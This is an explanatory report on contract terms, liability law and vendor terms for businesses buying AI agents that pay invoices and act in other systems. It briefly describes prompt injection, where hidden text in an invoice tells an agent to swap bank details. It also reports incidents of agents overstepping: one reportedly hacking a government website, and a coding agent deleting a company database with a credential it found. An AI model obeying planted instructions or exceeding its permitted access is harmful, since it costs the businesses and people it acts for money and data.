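# Contract terms for delegated authority when buying AI agents

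## What is being bought and who the parties are

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts in other systems towards a goal, sometimes without a person approving each action. Companies and public bodies now buy agents that pay invoices, change databases, send messages and place orders. They give these agents *delegated authority*, which is the set of actions an agent is allowed to take on the buyer's behalf. The term doesn't imply that the software is an agent in law, as a broker or an employee may be. In the purchase contract, the buyer and the firm selling the agent can agree on the limits of that authority, what records the seller must keep, who can stop the agent, and who pays for its mistakes.

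The word "agent" is little help in defining what is being sold, so a buyer has to look at what the product does. The European Commission, answering questions about the EU's AI Act, notes that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that people use the term inconsistently. It does see broad agreement that an agent takes in information from its surroundings and acts on that information. The Act covers agents anyway, through its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models.

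### What an agent does with an invoice

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice. An agent reads it, matches it to the purchase order, pays it and records the payment in the accounts.

A chatbot can help check an invoice against an order. Someone pastes in both documents, the chatbot says that the amounts agree, and a person then pays. Ordinary hosted accounting software can make the payment when somebody clicks a button or when a rule written in advance applies, such as paying on the due date if the order number and the amount are the same on both documents. If the supplier forgets to put the order number on the invoice, the rule fails and the invoice waits for a person. An agent can then search the open orders for one that looks right. Microsoft describes a feature, with a public preview dated January 2026, that lets its invoice agent look for the matching order even when the invoice has no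 unique reference to it.

Monash University's *What is Agentic AI?* distinguishes agents by their loop of deciding, acting, checking the result and adjusting. In its example, an analyst asks why distribution costs rose 12% in a quarter. The system writes a database query, which fails because a column has been renamed. It reads the error, rewrites the query, and traces the increase to a fuel surcharge in a carrier's contract, all without further input. A chatbot's user has to plan the steps, whereas an agent plans them itself, and that is most of what the buyer is paying for. It also makes the contract awkward to write, because nobody can list the steps beforehand. The buyer can only set limits on them, which is closer to handing a task to an outside firm than to licensing a program.

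According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary of guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, an agent includes a model, inputs, tools (the other programs it can operate), permissions, outside data sources and a memory. That guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), also advises organisations to consider the full range of solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes, because these may carry less risk than an agent. This advice is relevant before any contract talks begin. A standing order, for instance, is probably enough to pay a rent bill that is the same every month.

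Products sold as AI agents differ greatly in how much authority they need. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes one with limited authority. The agent watches a mailbox for PDF invoices and extracts the amounts and dates. It identifies the supplier by registration number or by name and address, and searches past transactions if that fails. It then suggests an account for each line and drafts a purchase invoice, but never posts an invoice to the accounts without human approval. A point like this, where the agent must wait for a named person to approve an action, is an *approval gate*.

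Other vendors require human approval at different points. In July 2026 Payouts.com launched finance agents that match invoices to orders, make the payments and reconcile the books, and ask for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits (Bacudo, 2026, *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*). In October 2026 the card network Visa and two billing firms, BILL and Billtrust, began a pilot in which BILL's agent starts and completes invoice payments with a digital stand-in for the customer's payment details. The pilot covers invoices that a person at the buyer has already approved (Bramwell, 2026, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*). Nobody has to confirm the payment itself, which *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (Business Standard, 2026) describes as payment without human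 authentication.

Visa expects automatic invoice payment to be among the first uses of agents to become commercially significant, but Hobart-Williams (2026), in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, reports that total transaction volume is still low.

The contract needs to account for the harm a mistaken action can do. The law firm Bristows points out that permission to read data carries a very different risk from permission to send messages or execute transactions, and recommends that contracts define what the system can do as well as what it can access. These definitions fit naturally in a *permission schedule*, an annex that lists what the agent may do, up to what limits, and what needs a person's approval.

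### The supply chain

At least three organisations usually stand behind an agent, and often four. The *buyer* is the organisation that uses it. The *vendor* sells it. The *model provider* is the firm whose AI model it runs on, and the *integrator*, where there is one, is the firm that the buyer hires to build the agent or connect it to existing systems. For an agent that pays invoices, a typical division looks like this:

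| Party | What it controls | Its contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The list of approved suppliers, the payment limits, access to the accounts and the bank, the quality of the invoice data | With the vendor, and with the integrator if it hires one |
| Vendor | The agent's built-in instructions and safeguards, its links to other systems, the timing of updates | With the buyer and with the model provider |
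| Model provider | The model, its versions and their withdrawal | With the vendor; often none with the buyer |
| Integrator | The design of the workflow and the settings and connections it builds | With the buyer |

One firm can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does as both vendor and model provider for its ChatGPT Agent, but most vendors do not. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all of them relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only the frontier AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. Nine of the 30 products let the customer choose among model providers. The index excludes single-purpose products, such as agents that only handle invoices, but there is no obvious reason why small specialist vendors would depend less on the big model firms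 than large general vendors do.

Control is less clearly divided than the table implies. In HubSpot's Breeze, one of the products Staufer and colleagues examined closely, business customers assemble their own agents from templates. HubSpot's platform picks the model automatically and supports only OpenAI's models. The customer writes the instructions and decides which actions need approval. Approval is on by default when a customer creates an agent, but agents that start automatically, for instance after a change in the data, can run in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product that neither side fully controls or can see into. HubSpot can't foresee every use of the agents, and the customer can't inspect the model they run on.

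Some firms further out have no contract in the chain. The law firm Buddle Findlay asks in *Agentic AI* who is liable when an agent causes harm because a third party's data feed gave it wrong information. The feed's owner may not know that an agent was using it.

Hiring an integrator gives the buyer a second contract, and responsibility for a failure may fall between the two. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) assumes that the buyer contracts directly with the firms that supply the AI tools and separately with the integrator, which works on those tools under the buyer's agreements. If the finished agent then fails, the integrator can blame a tool it didn't make, and the tool's supplier can blame the way the integrator set it up. Mayer Brown, also a law firm, proposes that responsibility should follow control, so that whoever has the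 right and the practical ability to make a decision bears more of its risk. This principle works well for a decision that one party plainly made, such as the choice of a payment limit, but less well when a vendor's update and an oddity in the buyer's data together cause a failure. Mayer Brown concedes that many causes of failure lie outside any one party's complete control.

According to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, the Singapore government's framework asks organisations to allocate responsibilities clearly, inside and outside the organisation, and to tie each agent to a person or department that authorises its actions. That doesn't settle who pays, but it does give the buyer a name to put on the permission schedule.

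### The contract terms

Lawyers have a small stock of devices for dividing risk along such a chain, nearly all of them older than AI.

- A *warranty* is a contractual promise about the product whose breach gives a claim for damages.
- An *indemnity* is a promise to cover a defined loss or a third party's claim.
- A *liability cap* is the most that one party can owe the other, and a *super-cap* is a higher cap for named kinds of loss.
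- A *carve-out* is an exception that takes a named kind of loss or claim out of a general rule, most often out of the cap.
- A *service level* is a measurable standard that the vendor must meet, such as the share of each month in which the service is available.
- A *flow-down* is a duty that a vendor must impose in turn on its own suppliers.

The last of these matters more than usual for agents because of the model provider. A vendor that promises the buyer thirty days' notice before the agent's underlying model changes can reliably keep that promise only if the model provider owes the vendor at least as much notice.

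Software vendors commonly promise that a product will perform according to its specification. Bristows observes that this warranty is harder to apply to a system that may give different outputs for the same input. One correct payment in a demonstration is weak evidence that the next thousand will be correct. Bristows suggests that the parties instead define expected behaviour, by setting out which kinds of action fall inside the system's intended scope and which fall outside it.

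### Three kinds of wrong action

Once there is a permission schedule, the parties can sort an agent's mistakes by it.

An *in-scope error* is a wrong action of a kind the agent was permitted to take. For example, an agent permitted to pay approved suppliers might pay one of them $6,000 on a bill for $600. An *out-of-scope action* is one the permission schedule did not allow, such as paying an unapproved firm. A *manipulated action* is one caused by instructions that an outsider placed in material the agent reads. A fraudster might send a PDF invoice containing an instruction, in tiny white text, to replace the supplier's bank details. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the documents it processes as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Microsoft says it tested its invoice agent against malicious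 invoice content.

The type of failure affects what the buyer and vendor can argue afterwards. If the agent makes an error within its scope, the vendor can reply that the buyer authorised payments of that kind. If it acts outside its scope, the buyer can point to the schedule that sets the limits. If a third party manipulates it with a fraudulent invoice, neither side is likely to find the main wrongdoer, so they are left to argue about which of them was responsible for blocking the invoice.

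Buddle Findlay treats any action the organisation did not intend as unauthorised, even one within the broad parameters it had set. Bristows singles out the case in which a system stays within its technical permissions but goes outside the scope the customer had in mind. Suppose the schedule sets a limit of $10,000 but the agent's bank login has no limit. A $14,000 payment would go through, but it would still be out of scope because the test is what the schedule allowed. An intention the buyer never wrote down doesn't count either, so buyers have good reason to write theirs down. Manipulation can also overlap with the other two kinds. If a forged bill for $3,000 leads the agent to pay an approved supplier for goods nobody ordered, the payment is a manipulated action but also, on its face, a payment of a permitted kind. A contract that treats the two differently has to state which treatment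 applies when they overlap.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company pays a vendor $240,000 a year for an agent that pays supplier invoices. The permission schedule allows the agent to pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 per invoice. The vendor releases an update, and over a weekend the agent pays 300 invoices that the company had already paid. The duplicate payments average $4,000 and total $1.2 million. They all go to approved suppliers and none exceeds the limit, so under this schedule they are in-scope errors. If the schedule had allowed the agent to pay only unpaid invoices, they would have been out-of-scope actions.

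## Who is bound when an automated system makes a mistake

If the vendor's contract doesn't cover duplicate payments, general law determines who bears the $1.2 million loss. Most of that law predates AI agents. It comes from court cases about an insurer's computer, a pair of trading programs and an airline's chatbot, and from legislation on online commerce. Under nearly all of it, a company is responsible to outsiders for what its software does, whether or not anyone at the company intended it.

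### Court decisions on computer errors

In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a driver had let his car insurance lapse by not paying the premium. He then had an accident, reported it and sent in the overdue money. State Farm's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. State Farm went to court to avoid covering the accident, and complained that holding a company to its computer's actions showed a distaste for modern business practices. The US federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that a computer follows the information and directions that people supply, and "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." It traced the reinstatement to oversights by State Farm's staff and held the company to the policy.

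People at the company that owned the computer had made errors, so the judges had no reason to consider a system that goes wrong even though its owner's staff did everything properly. A buyer is in roughly that position when its vendor releases a faulty update, since the buyer's staff wrote few of the directions that its agent follows.

In *Quoine v. B2C2*, a Singapore case, both sides used trading software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and a program that supplied it with buy and sell orders. In April 2017, Quoine's staff failed to update some related systems after a password change, so the program lost its feed of outside prices and stopped placing orders. Quoine's software then began closing out the positions of customers who had traded on borrowed funds, buying ether for them at the best price it could find. The offers it found came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a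 fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked usable market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld B2C2's claim for breach of contract by four judges to one. Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible, but Quoine argued that these trades were void for mistake, since nobody would knowingly pay 250 times the market price. One side's mistake generally undoes a contract only if the other side knew of it, or in some circumstances ought to have known. Nobody at B2C2 was watching when the programs traded, so the majority asked whether the programmer who wrote B2C2's software had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price,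 and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had not, so the trades stood. The court left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. I expect many business people would find this test fairer, but the majority's test is the law in Singapore.

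Both programs in the case were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The majority's test depends on this, because a programmer who has fixed a price in advance can later testify about why. An agent built on a language model may produce a price that nobody chose. *Quoine* leaves open whether the relevant state of mind would then be that of the vendor's engineers, the model provider's engineers, or the employee who typed the instruction.

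In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline liable for wrong information from its website chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page to which the chatbot linked, ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused his refund. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the submission remarkable. It held that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. It found negligent misrepresentation and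 awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Lawyers cite *Moffatt* constantly, perhaps more than a small-claims ruling warrants. It doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada offered no evidence on how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal awarded damages for bad advice without having to decide whether a chatbot can commit a company to a contract. The tribunal also wasn't asked whether Air Canada could recover anything from whoever supplied the chatbot.

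### Statutes on electronic agents

The law in most of the United States has for years allowed software to make contracts. Every state except New York has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program, or other automated means, that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person reviewing each step. An AI agent that pays invoices fits this definition well. The drafters' official comments treat such a program as a tool and its user as responsible for the results.

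Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the resulting terms. So a buyer can't escape an order merely by proving that no employee saw it. A person can also form a contract with the other side's software.

Section 14 leaves the content of the contract to other law, and Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, expects much of the trouble to arise there. In one of his examples, a company's procurement agent places a routine order through a direct software connection, and the supplier's current terms contain new limits on its liability that no person has read. A court would have to decide whether the company accepted those terms when it set the agent up, when the agent placed the order, or not at all. Courts usually enforce standard online terms because the customer had a chance to read them, and that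 reasoning is weaker when only software went through the checkout. Patel, a lawyer, thinks this could help a party that wants to escape the terms. He still expects courts to be reluctant to strike them out, and a business buyer will probably get less sympathy than a consumer.

Section 10 covers changes and errors in transmission, but is less helpful than a buyer might hope. One rule applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors, such as requiring a confirming message for any order above 500 units. If only one party follows the procedure, that party can avoid the effect of an erroneous message that the procedure would have caught.

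Another rule protects people who make mistakes when dealing with a machine. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 into another party's automated system can cancel if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The person must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what arrived, and have taken no benefit from it. The parties can't contract out of this rule.

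That protection covers an individual's error in dealing with *someone else's* electronic agent, not an error by a company's own agent. It can even count against the buyer, because if a supplier's clerk mistypes a price while dealing with the buyer's purchasing agent, and the agent offers no way to correct it, the clerk's employer may be able to cancel. If the buyer's agent gets the price wrong, section 10 leaves the buyer with its contract and the ordinary law of mistake. In most US states that law allows a party to cancel for its own serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of it, or if enforcement would be unconscionable. This is somewhat more generous than the test in *Quoine*, but a supplier who receives a plausible order has no reason to suspect a mistake.

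The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, partly with AI in mind. It has no force until a country enacts it. The model law attributes an automated system's actions according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result is not a reason to deny that attribution.

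The model law does, however, prevent the other party from relying on an action that the party using the system could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew this or could reasonably be expected to have known. Under a rule like that, *Quoine* might well have gone the other way, since a price of 250 times the market would make most traders suspect an error. A second payment of $4,000 from a regular customer is a much less obvious error, because suppliers routinely receive deposits and payments in advance.

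### Whether the software is an agent in law

Because these systems are called "agents", people often turn to agency law, the rules under which one person acts for another. If those rules applied, a permission schedule would have a role in them. A human agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal has allowed. The agent may also have *apparent authority* when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may do something, even if the principal has privately forbidden it.

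Deborah DeMott argues in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) that an AI agent is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and the common-law agent of neither. She was the sole reporter, in effect the chief drafter, of the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, on which US judges rely heavily. Mik reviews her argument in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026). In DeMott's account, agency is a relationship of consent between two persons. A common-law agent owes loyalty to the principal, remains under the principal's control, and is liable for losses it causes, so it needs assets. Software can't consent or be loyal, and it has no assets. Only a legislature could make it a legal person, however independently it operates.

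In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White make what is probably still the strongest case against the tool theory. They object that it can bind a company to anything its software does, however erratic, because a tool has no scope of authority to exceed. Companies already give software a defined range of tasks, much as they do with staff, and courts applying agency law have centuries of experience in deciding what falls within such a range. Chopra and White also doubt that full legal personhood is necessary. In Roman law, slaves were not persons but could make contracts that bound their masters, and the common law has long let people bind a principal to contracts they could not have made for themselves. A court could therefore apply the rules on authority to software without deciding that it has rights.

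Burgess (2026) takes a more radical position in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, applying a theory of cooperation between independent systems. He imagines the law treating an AI agent first as an artefact, then as a minor, and eventually as a responsible individual. For now, though, he leaves final responsibility with the end user who chose to use the whole chain of services, which is unfavourable to buyers.

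DeMott's view is clearly the better account of current US law. Her 2006 restatement describes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them, and the official comments on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act do the same. Chopra and White are more persuasive on what the law could become. But the choice between these views matters less to a buyer than the intensity of the debate suggests. Suppose the company in the invented case also lets an agent place orders, again up to $10,000 each.

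| What happens | If the software is an instrument | If agency law applied |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders $8,000 of parts that nobody wanted | The order binds the buyer | The order binds the buyer, because the agent had actual authority |
| The agent orders $14,000 of parts, and the supplier doesn't know about the limit | The order probably binds the buyer | The order probably binds the buyer through apparent authority, if the buyer presented the software as able to order |
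| The agent orders $14,000 of parts, and the buyer had told the supplier about the limit | The buyer can argue that the supplier knew of the mistake | The order doesn't bind the buyer |
| The agent has read an email about a defect in the parts, and no employee has | The email has arrived, but whether the buyer "knew" of the defect is arguable | The buyer counts as knowing |

The theories produce the most similar results when the supplier doesn't know about the limit on the agent's authority, which is usually the case because buyers rarely show suppliers their permission schedules. Whichever theory a court prefers, a buyer that wants to rely on the limit against outsiders should tell them about it.

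DeMott would keep apparent authority as an "anchor point" for liability where a company presents a tool to outsiders as if it could act for the company. Mik questions whether the doctrine adds anything, because if the software is a tool, its user is liable anyway. The doctrine also requires the outsider to perceive a principal and a separate agent, and Mik doubts that anyone shopping on Amazon's website would distinguish the company from its bot. The tribunal in *Moffatt* treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website. The doctrine fits even less well where an agent works in the background, as most invoice agents do.

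Agency law could hurt a buyer most through imputed knowledge. The law normally treats a principal as knowing the important facts that its agent knows. DeMott suggests that applying this rule to AI could simplify litigation, but she also treats it as a reason for caution about calling the software an agent. Mik is wary too, because lawyers developed the rule for human knowledge, and nobody can readily extract what a neural network "knows". In the duplicate-payment case, the agent had access to accounts showing that the company had already paid all 300 invoices. Someone who knowingly pays money they don't owe often can't get it back. If a court treated the agent's access as the buyer's knowledge, a supplier could argue that the second payments were voluntary. That argument would be strained, but the buyer has no reason to invite it by insisting that its software is an agent.

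### Blaming the software

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, rejects the kind of defence that Air Canada tried. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, an interviewer asked him how existing law applied after OpenAI told Australia that one of its agents had hacked a government website. In a reply quoted in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026), Ferguson said he would go on resisting "anthropomorphizing of these tools" while he was chairman. Companies had announced that their agents broke loose, he said, but the audit trails showed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it." He granted that "agentic AI" could be a useful name for a new tool, but said that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

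Ferguson didn't say which firm is responsible when one builds an agent and another uses it. His record suggests that he looks first for the party that gave the instruction. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025, when Ferguson was chairman. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), he would hold the provider of such a tool liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it unlawfully. On that view, a buyer that directs an agent is more exposed than the vendor that supplied it, unless the vendor also misled people or had reason to expect the unlawful use.

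Brinsa rightly notes that Ferguson's remarks are an enforcement instinct, not based on any rule or court decision. The hammer comparison is also imperfect. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's main database in about nine seconds, using a credential it had found in an unrelated file. Nobody had instructed the agent to do this. The deletion was out of scope and broke PocketOS's written safety rules, but the agent's technical access allowed it. PocketOS would still struggle to tell its own customers that the software was to blame.

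Within days of Ferguson's remarks, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). Given that focus, the agency would probably not be interested in 300 extra payments to suppliers, but it might be if an agent charged 300 consumers twice. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan expects companies under FTC scrutiny to need records of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and what limits applied.

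California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, rules out the same excuse by stopping a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself. The word "used" brings buyers under the law, which is described in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), a summary of an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. Elsewhere, a buyer sued for negligence may be liable even if it couldn't have foreseen exactly what its agent would do. Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that a defendant need only have foreseen the kind of harm, not the precise way it came about. They also argue that, after so many published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, the unpredictability of agents is itself part of the foreseeable risk.

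### Disputes that reach past the buyer

*Mobley v. Workday* shows that a vendor can face claims from people it has no contract with. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday but not the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

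US anti-discrimination statutes apply to an employer's agents as well as the employer. Workday said it merely supplied software, but in July 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim against it proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring decisions to Workday by having it reject some candidates and advance others. She refused to let the result depend on whether a person or a program did the screening. The agent in this theory is Workday, a company that can consent, owe duties and pay damages, although PYMNTS describes the screening tool as the agent. The ruling is therefore compatible with DeMott's view.

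In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. Blycha and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still cite the case only for the 2024 decision to let the claim proceed. The case gives vendors a reason to be careful about advertising how much judgment their AI agents exercise, because a vendor looks more like the customer's legal agent as it takes over more of the customer's decision. The case helps buyers less, because an employer remains liable for discrimination in its own hiring even if its vendor is liable too.

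*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns a third party that doesn't want the agent on its site at all. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a user who is logged in to an Amazon account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from Amazon accounts, holding that the users' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's.

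On August 4, 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, vacated that order. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended heavily on the word "access". The statute applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Because the judges regarded the assistant as a tool, they considered the user to be the person accessing Amazon's computers. They also relied on how the product works. Comet runs on the user's own machine, where the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and the judges did not count receiving screenshots and returning instructions as entering Amazon's computers.

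Amazon called Perplexity's assistant "uniquely reckless" in a petition asking the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10. The case has gone back to the district court, and the assistant can shop on Amazon in the meantime.

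A buyer shouldn't conclude from the ruling that its own permission overrides a platform's refusal. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that the ruling addressed a question new to the courts and depended on the facts presented. The law firm Pearl Cohen adds that the judges expressly left open Perplexity's liability in other contexts, including tort, and Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. The firm expects those terms to become the main point of dispute.

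If an agent logs in to a supplier's website to collect invoices and the supplier's terms ban automated access, the obvious defendant to a claim for breach is the buyer, which holds the account and accepted the terms. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Perplexity*, the user is also the one who "accesses" the site, which helps the vendor more than the buyer. But many business agents run on the vendor's servers and connect to outside systems from there, so a court could distinguish *Perplexity* and find that the vendor itself accessed the supplier's computers. A buyer should find out where its agent runs before relying on the ruling.

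### Where the first loss falls

The duplicate payments put $1.2 million of the buyer's money in its suppliers' accounts, and the buyer has to decide whom to ask for it.

The buyer is unlikely to recover the money from the bank, because the agent used the buyer's own credentials. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs business funds transfers in the United States, a customer is generally responsible for a payment order it authorised. Article 4A can shift the loss from a duplicate payment to the bank, but only if the two had agreed on a security procedure to detect errors, the customer followed it, and the bank would have caught the duplicate had it followed it too.

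The buyer has a better chance of recovering the money from the suppliers. They had already been paid what they were owed, so the law of restitution generally entitles the buyer to its money back. Most honest suppliers will refund it or credit it against the next bill. But a supplier that spent the money in good faith, believing it was due, may have a defence, and one that has gone bankrupt may have nothing left to return. The payments average $4,000, and most would cost more than that to sue over. In the meantime, the buyer has to spend staff time on recovery and go without the cash.

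The buyer can still seek to recover the loss from the vendor, whose update came just before the error. If no clause covers this loss, the buyer has to prove that the vendor broke some other promise or was negligent, and many US courts refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties to a contract. A contract can pass the loss on to the vendor, but it doesn't reduce what the buyer owes to anyone else. As Frankfurt Kurnit warns in the analysis that PYMNTS summarises, such terms "do not bind consumers or regulators".

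The buyer also needs evidence. Patel expects the party least able to reconstruct a disputed transaction to bear more of the loss. The buyer can show from its bank statements that it paid twice, but to explain the second payment it probably needs the vendor's records of what the update changed and what the agent did that weekend.

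## What vendors' standard terms say, and the cloud contracts behind them

The company that paid 300 bills twice now has to read its contract with the vendor. The vendor probably wrote it, starting from the software-as-a-service (SaaS) terms that software firms have used since around 2000 to rent out hosted programs. Under those terms, the customer gets access to a program on the vendor's servers and is responsible for how it uses it. This division of responsibility made sense when the program did nothing until a person clicked a button, and vendors have mostly kept it for agents.

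### Who answers for the agent's actions

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares the terms for nine coding assistants, which were among the first agents to sell widely. It covers 14 documents, as they stood in February 2026, from providers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and GitHub. Two researchers independently read the documents and coded the clauses on four dimensions: ownership, responsibility and liability, the provider's use of data, and wording that anticipates automated or delegated use. They discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed.

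The providers gave users the rights in whatever the tool produced and left them responsible for checking that it was correct and lawful. They differed on when users had to cover the provider's losses. Replit required users to cover any loss it suffered from their use of its platform. Cursor required this only where a claim arose from unauthorised use, a breach of law or of someone's rights, or content the user had submitted.

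Treude objects that such terms treat delegating work to an agent the same as using a tool. Under them, a programmer who accepts one suggested line of code carries the same responsibility as one who lets an agent rewrite a whole system overnight. That was reasonable while programmers read each suggestion, but checking gets harder as the agent does more.

The sample is small and mixed. It includes consumer terms, a plug-in licence and a 2023 service level agreement for CodeWhisperer, which Amazon has since absorbed into another product. It is a better guide to vendors' starting positions than to the terms a company would agree to for an invoice agent.

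For Anthropic, for example, the sample includes only the consumer terms and the usage policy. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) define "Actions" as steps the service takes on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software, and make the user responsible for all of them. The user also accepts that actions may not operate as intended, and agrees not to rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy, which is hard to do after a payment has been sent. Anthropic's total liability is limited to the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous six months. These terms cover Claude.ai and Claude Pro even when an organisation uses them. If an employee connects a $20-a-month subscription to the company's accounts, the most anyone could claim under the contract is $120.

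OpenAI now has a specific rule on agents for its business customers as well. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' online terms, dates it to September 30, 2026. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and are responsible for what it does and shares on their behalf. They must supervise it to a degree that suits the task, set appropriate limits and review its actions. They are also responsible for any payment the agent makes, and must monitor their own accounts and promptly raise any error with the bank or payment provider. The company with the duplicate payments is unlikely to recover anything from its bank, so raising the error there would do little for it.

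These service terms prevail over the customer's main agreement with OpenAI if the two conflict. A buyer that negotiates a better clause on agents' actions in the main agreement therefore also needs a line saying that the clause overrides the service terms. I expect buyers to miss this fairly often, because the service terms are on a separate web page that OpenAI updates every few weeks or months.

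In the May 2025 version of that main agreement, OpenAI warranted that its services would conform to their documentation "in all material respects". This warranty helps a buyer if the documentation states that the agent won't pay an invoice twice, but product manuals usually describe features and seldom promise results. OpenAI accepted no liability for beta services. Buyers of agents should check for this exclusion, since vendors often release new agent features as previews. The agreement also let a customer leave if an update materially reduced what the services could do, but not if an update made them do too much.

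Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its main business contract, cover inputs and outputs but have no separate rule for actions, although further terms apply to particular services. Customers must evaluate whether outputs are appropriate before using them, including by human review where appropriate, and a payment instruction written by an Anthropic model is presumably an output. A buyer that let its agent pay without an approval step would have to explain why it thought review unnecessary. Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and gives no warranty about how well it works.

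Both companies protect business customers against claims that the service or its output infringes someone's intellectual property, and neither caps that protection. But both exclude claims that arise from combining the output with other firms' products, where an agent does nearly all its work. OpenAI also withdraws the protection if the customer disabled or ignored a relevant safety feature.

| | OpenAI, business | Anthropic, business | Anthropic, consumer |
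|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the agent's actions | Customer | No separate rule, but the customer answers for all activity under its account | User |
| Promise about performance | Conformity with the documentation | None | None |
| Outsiders' claims that the vendor covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None, and the user covers claims against Anthropic |
| Most the vendor owes for other losses | Payments in the previous 12 months | Fees in the previous 12 months | The greater of six months' payments and $100 |

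OpenAI's column combines its current service terms with the May 2025 agreement. A newer agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, and still caps recovery at twelve months' payments, according to the summary in ConductAtlas (2026). At least in the 2025 version, OpenAI's cap didn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's business terms make no such exception, though the law may impose one.

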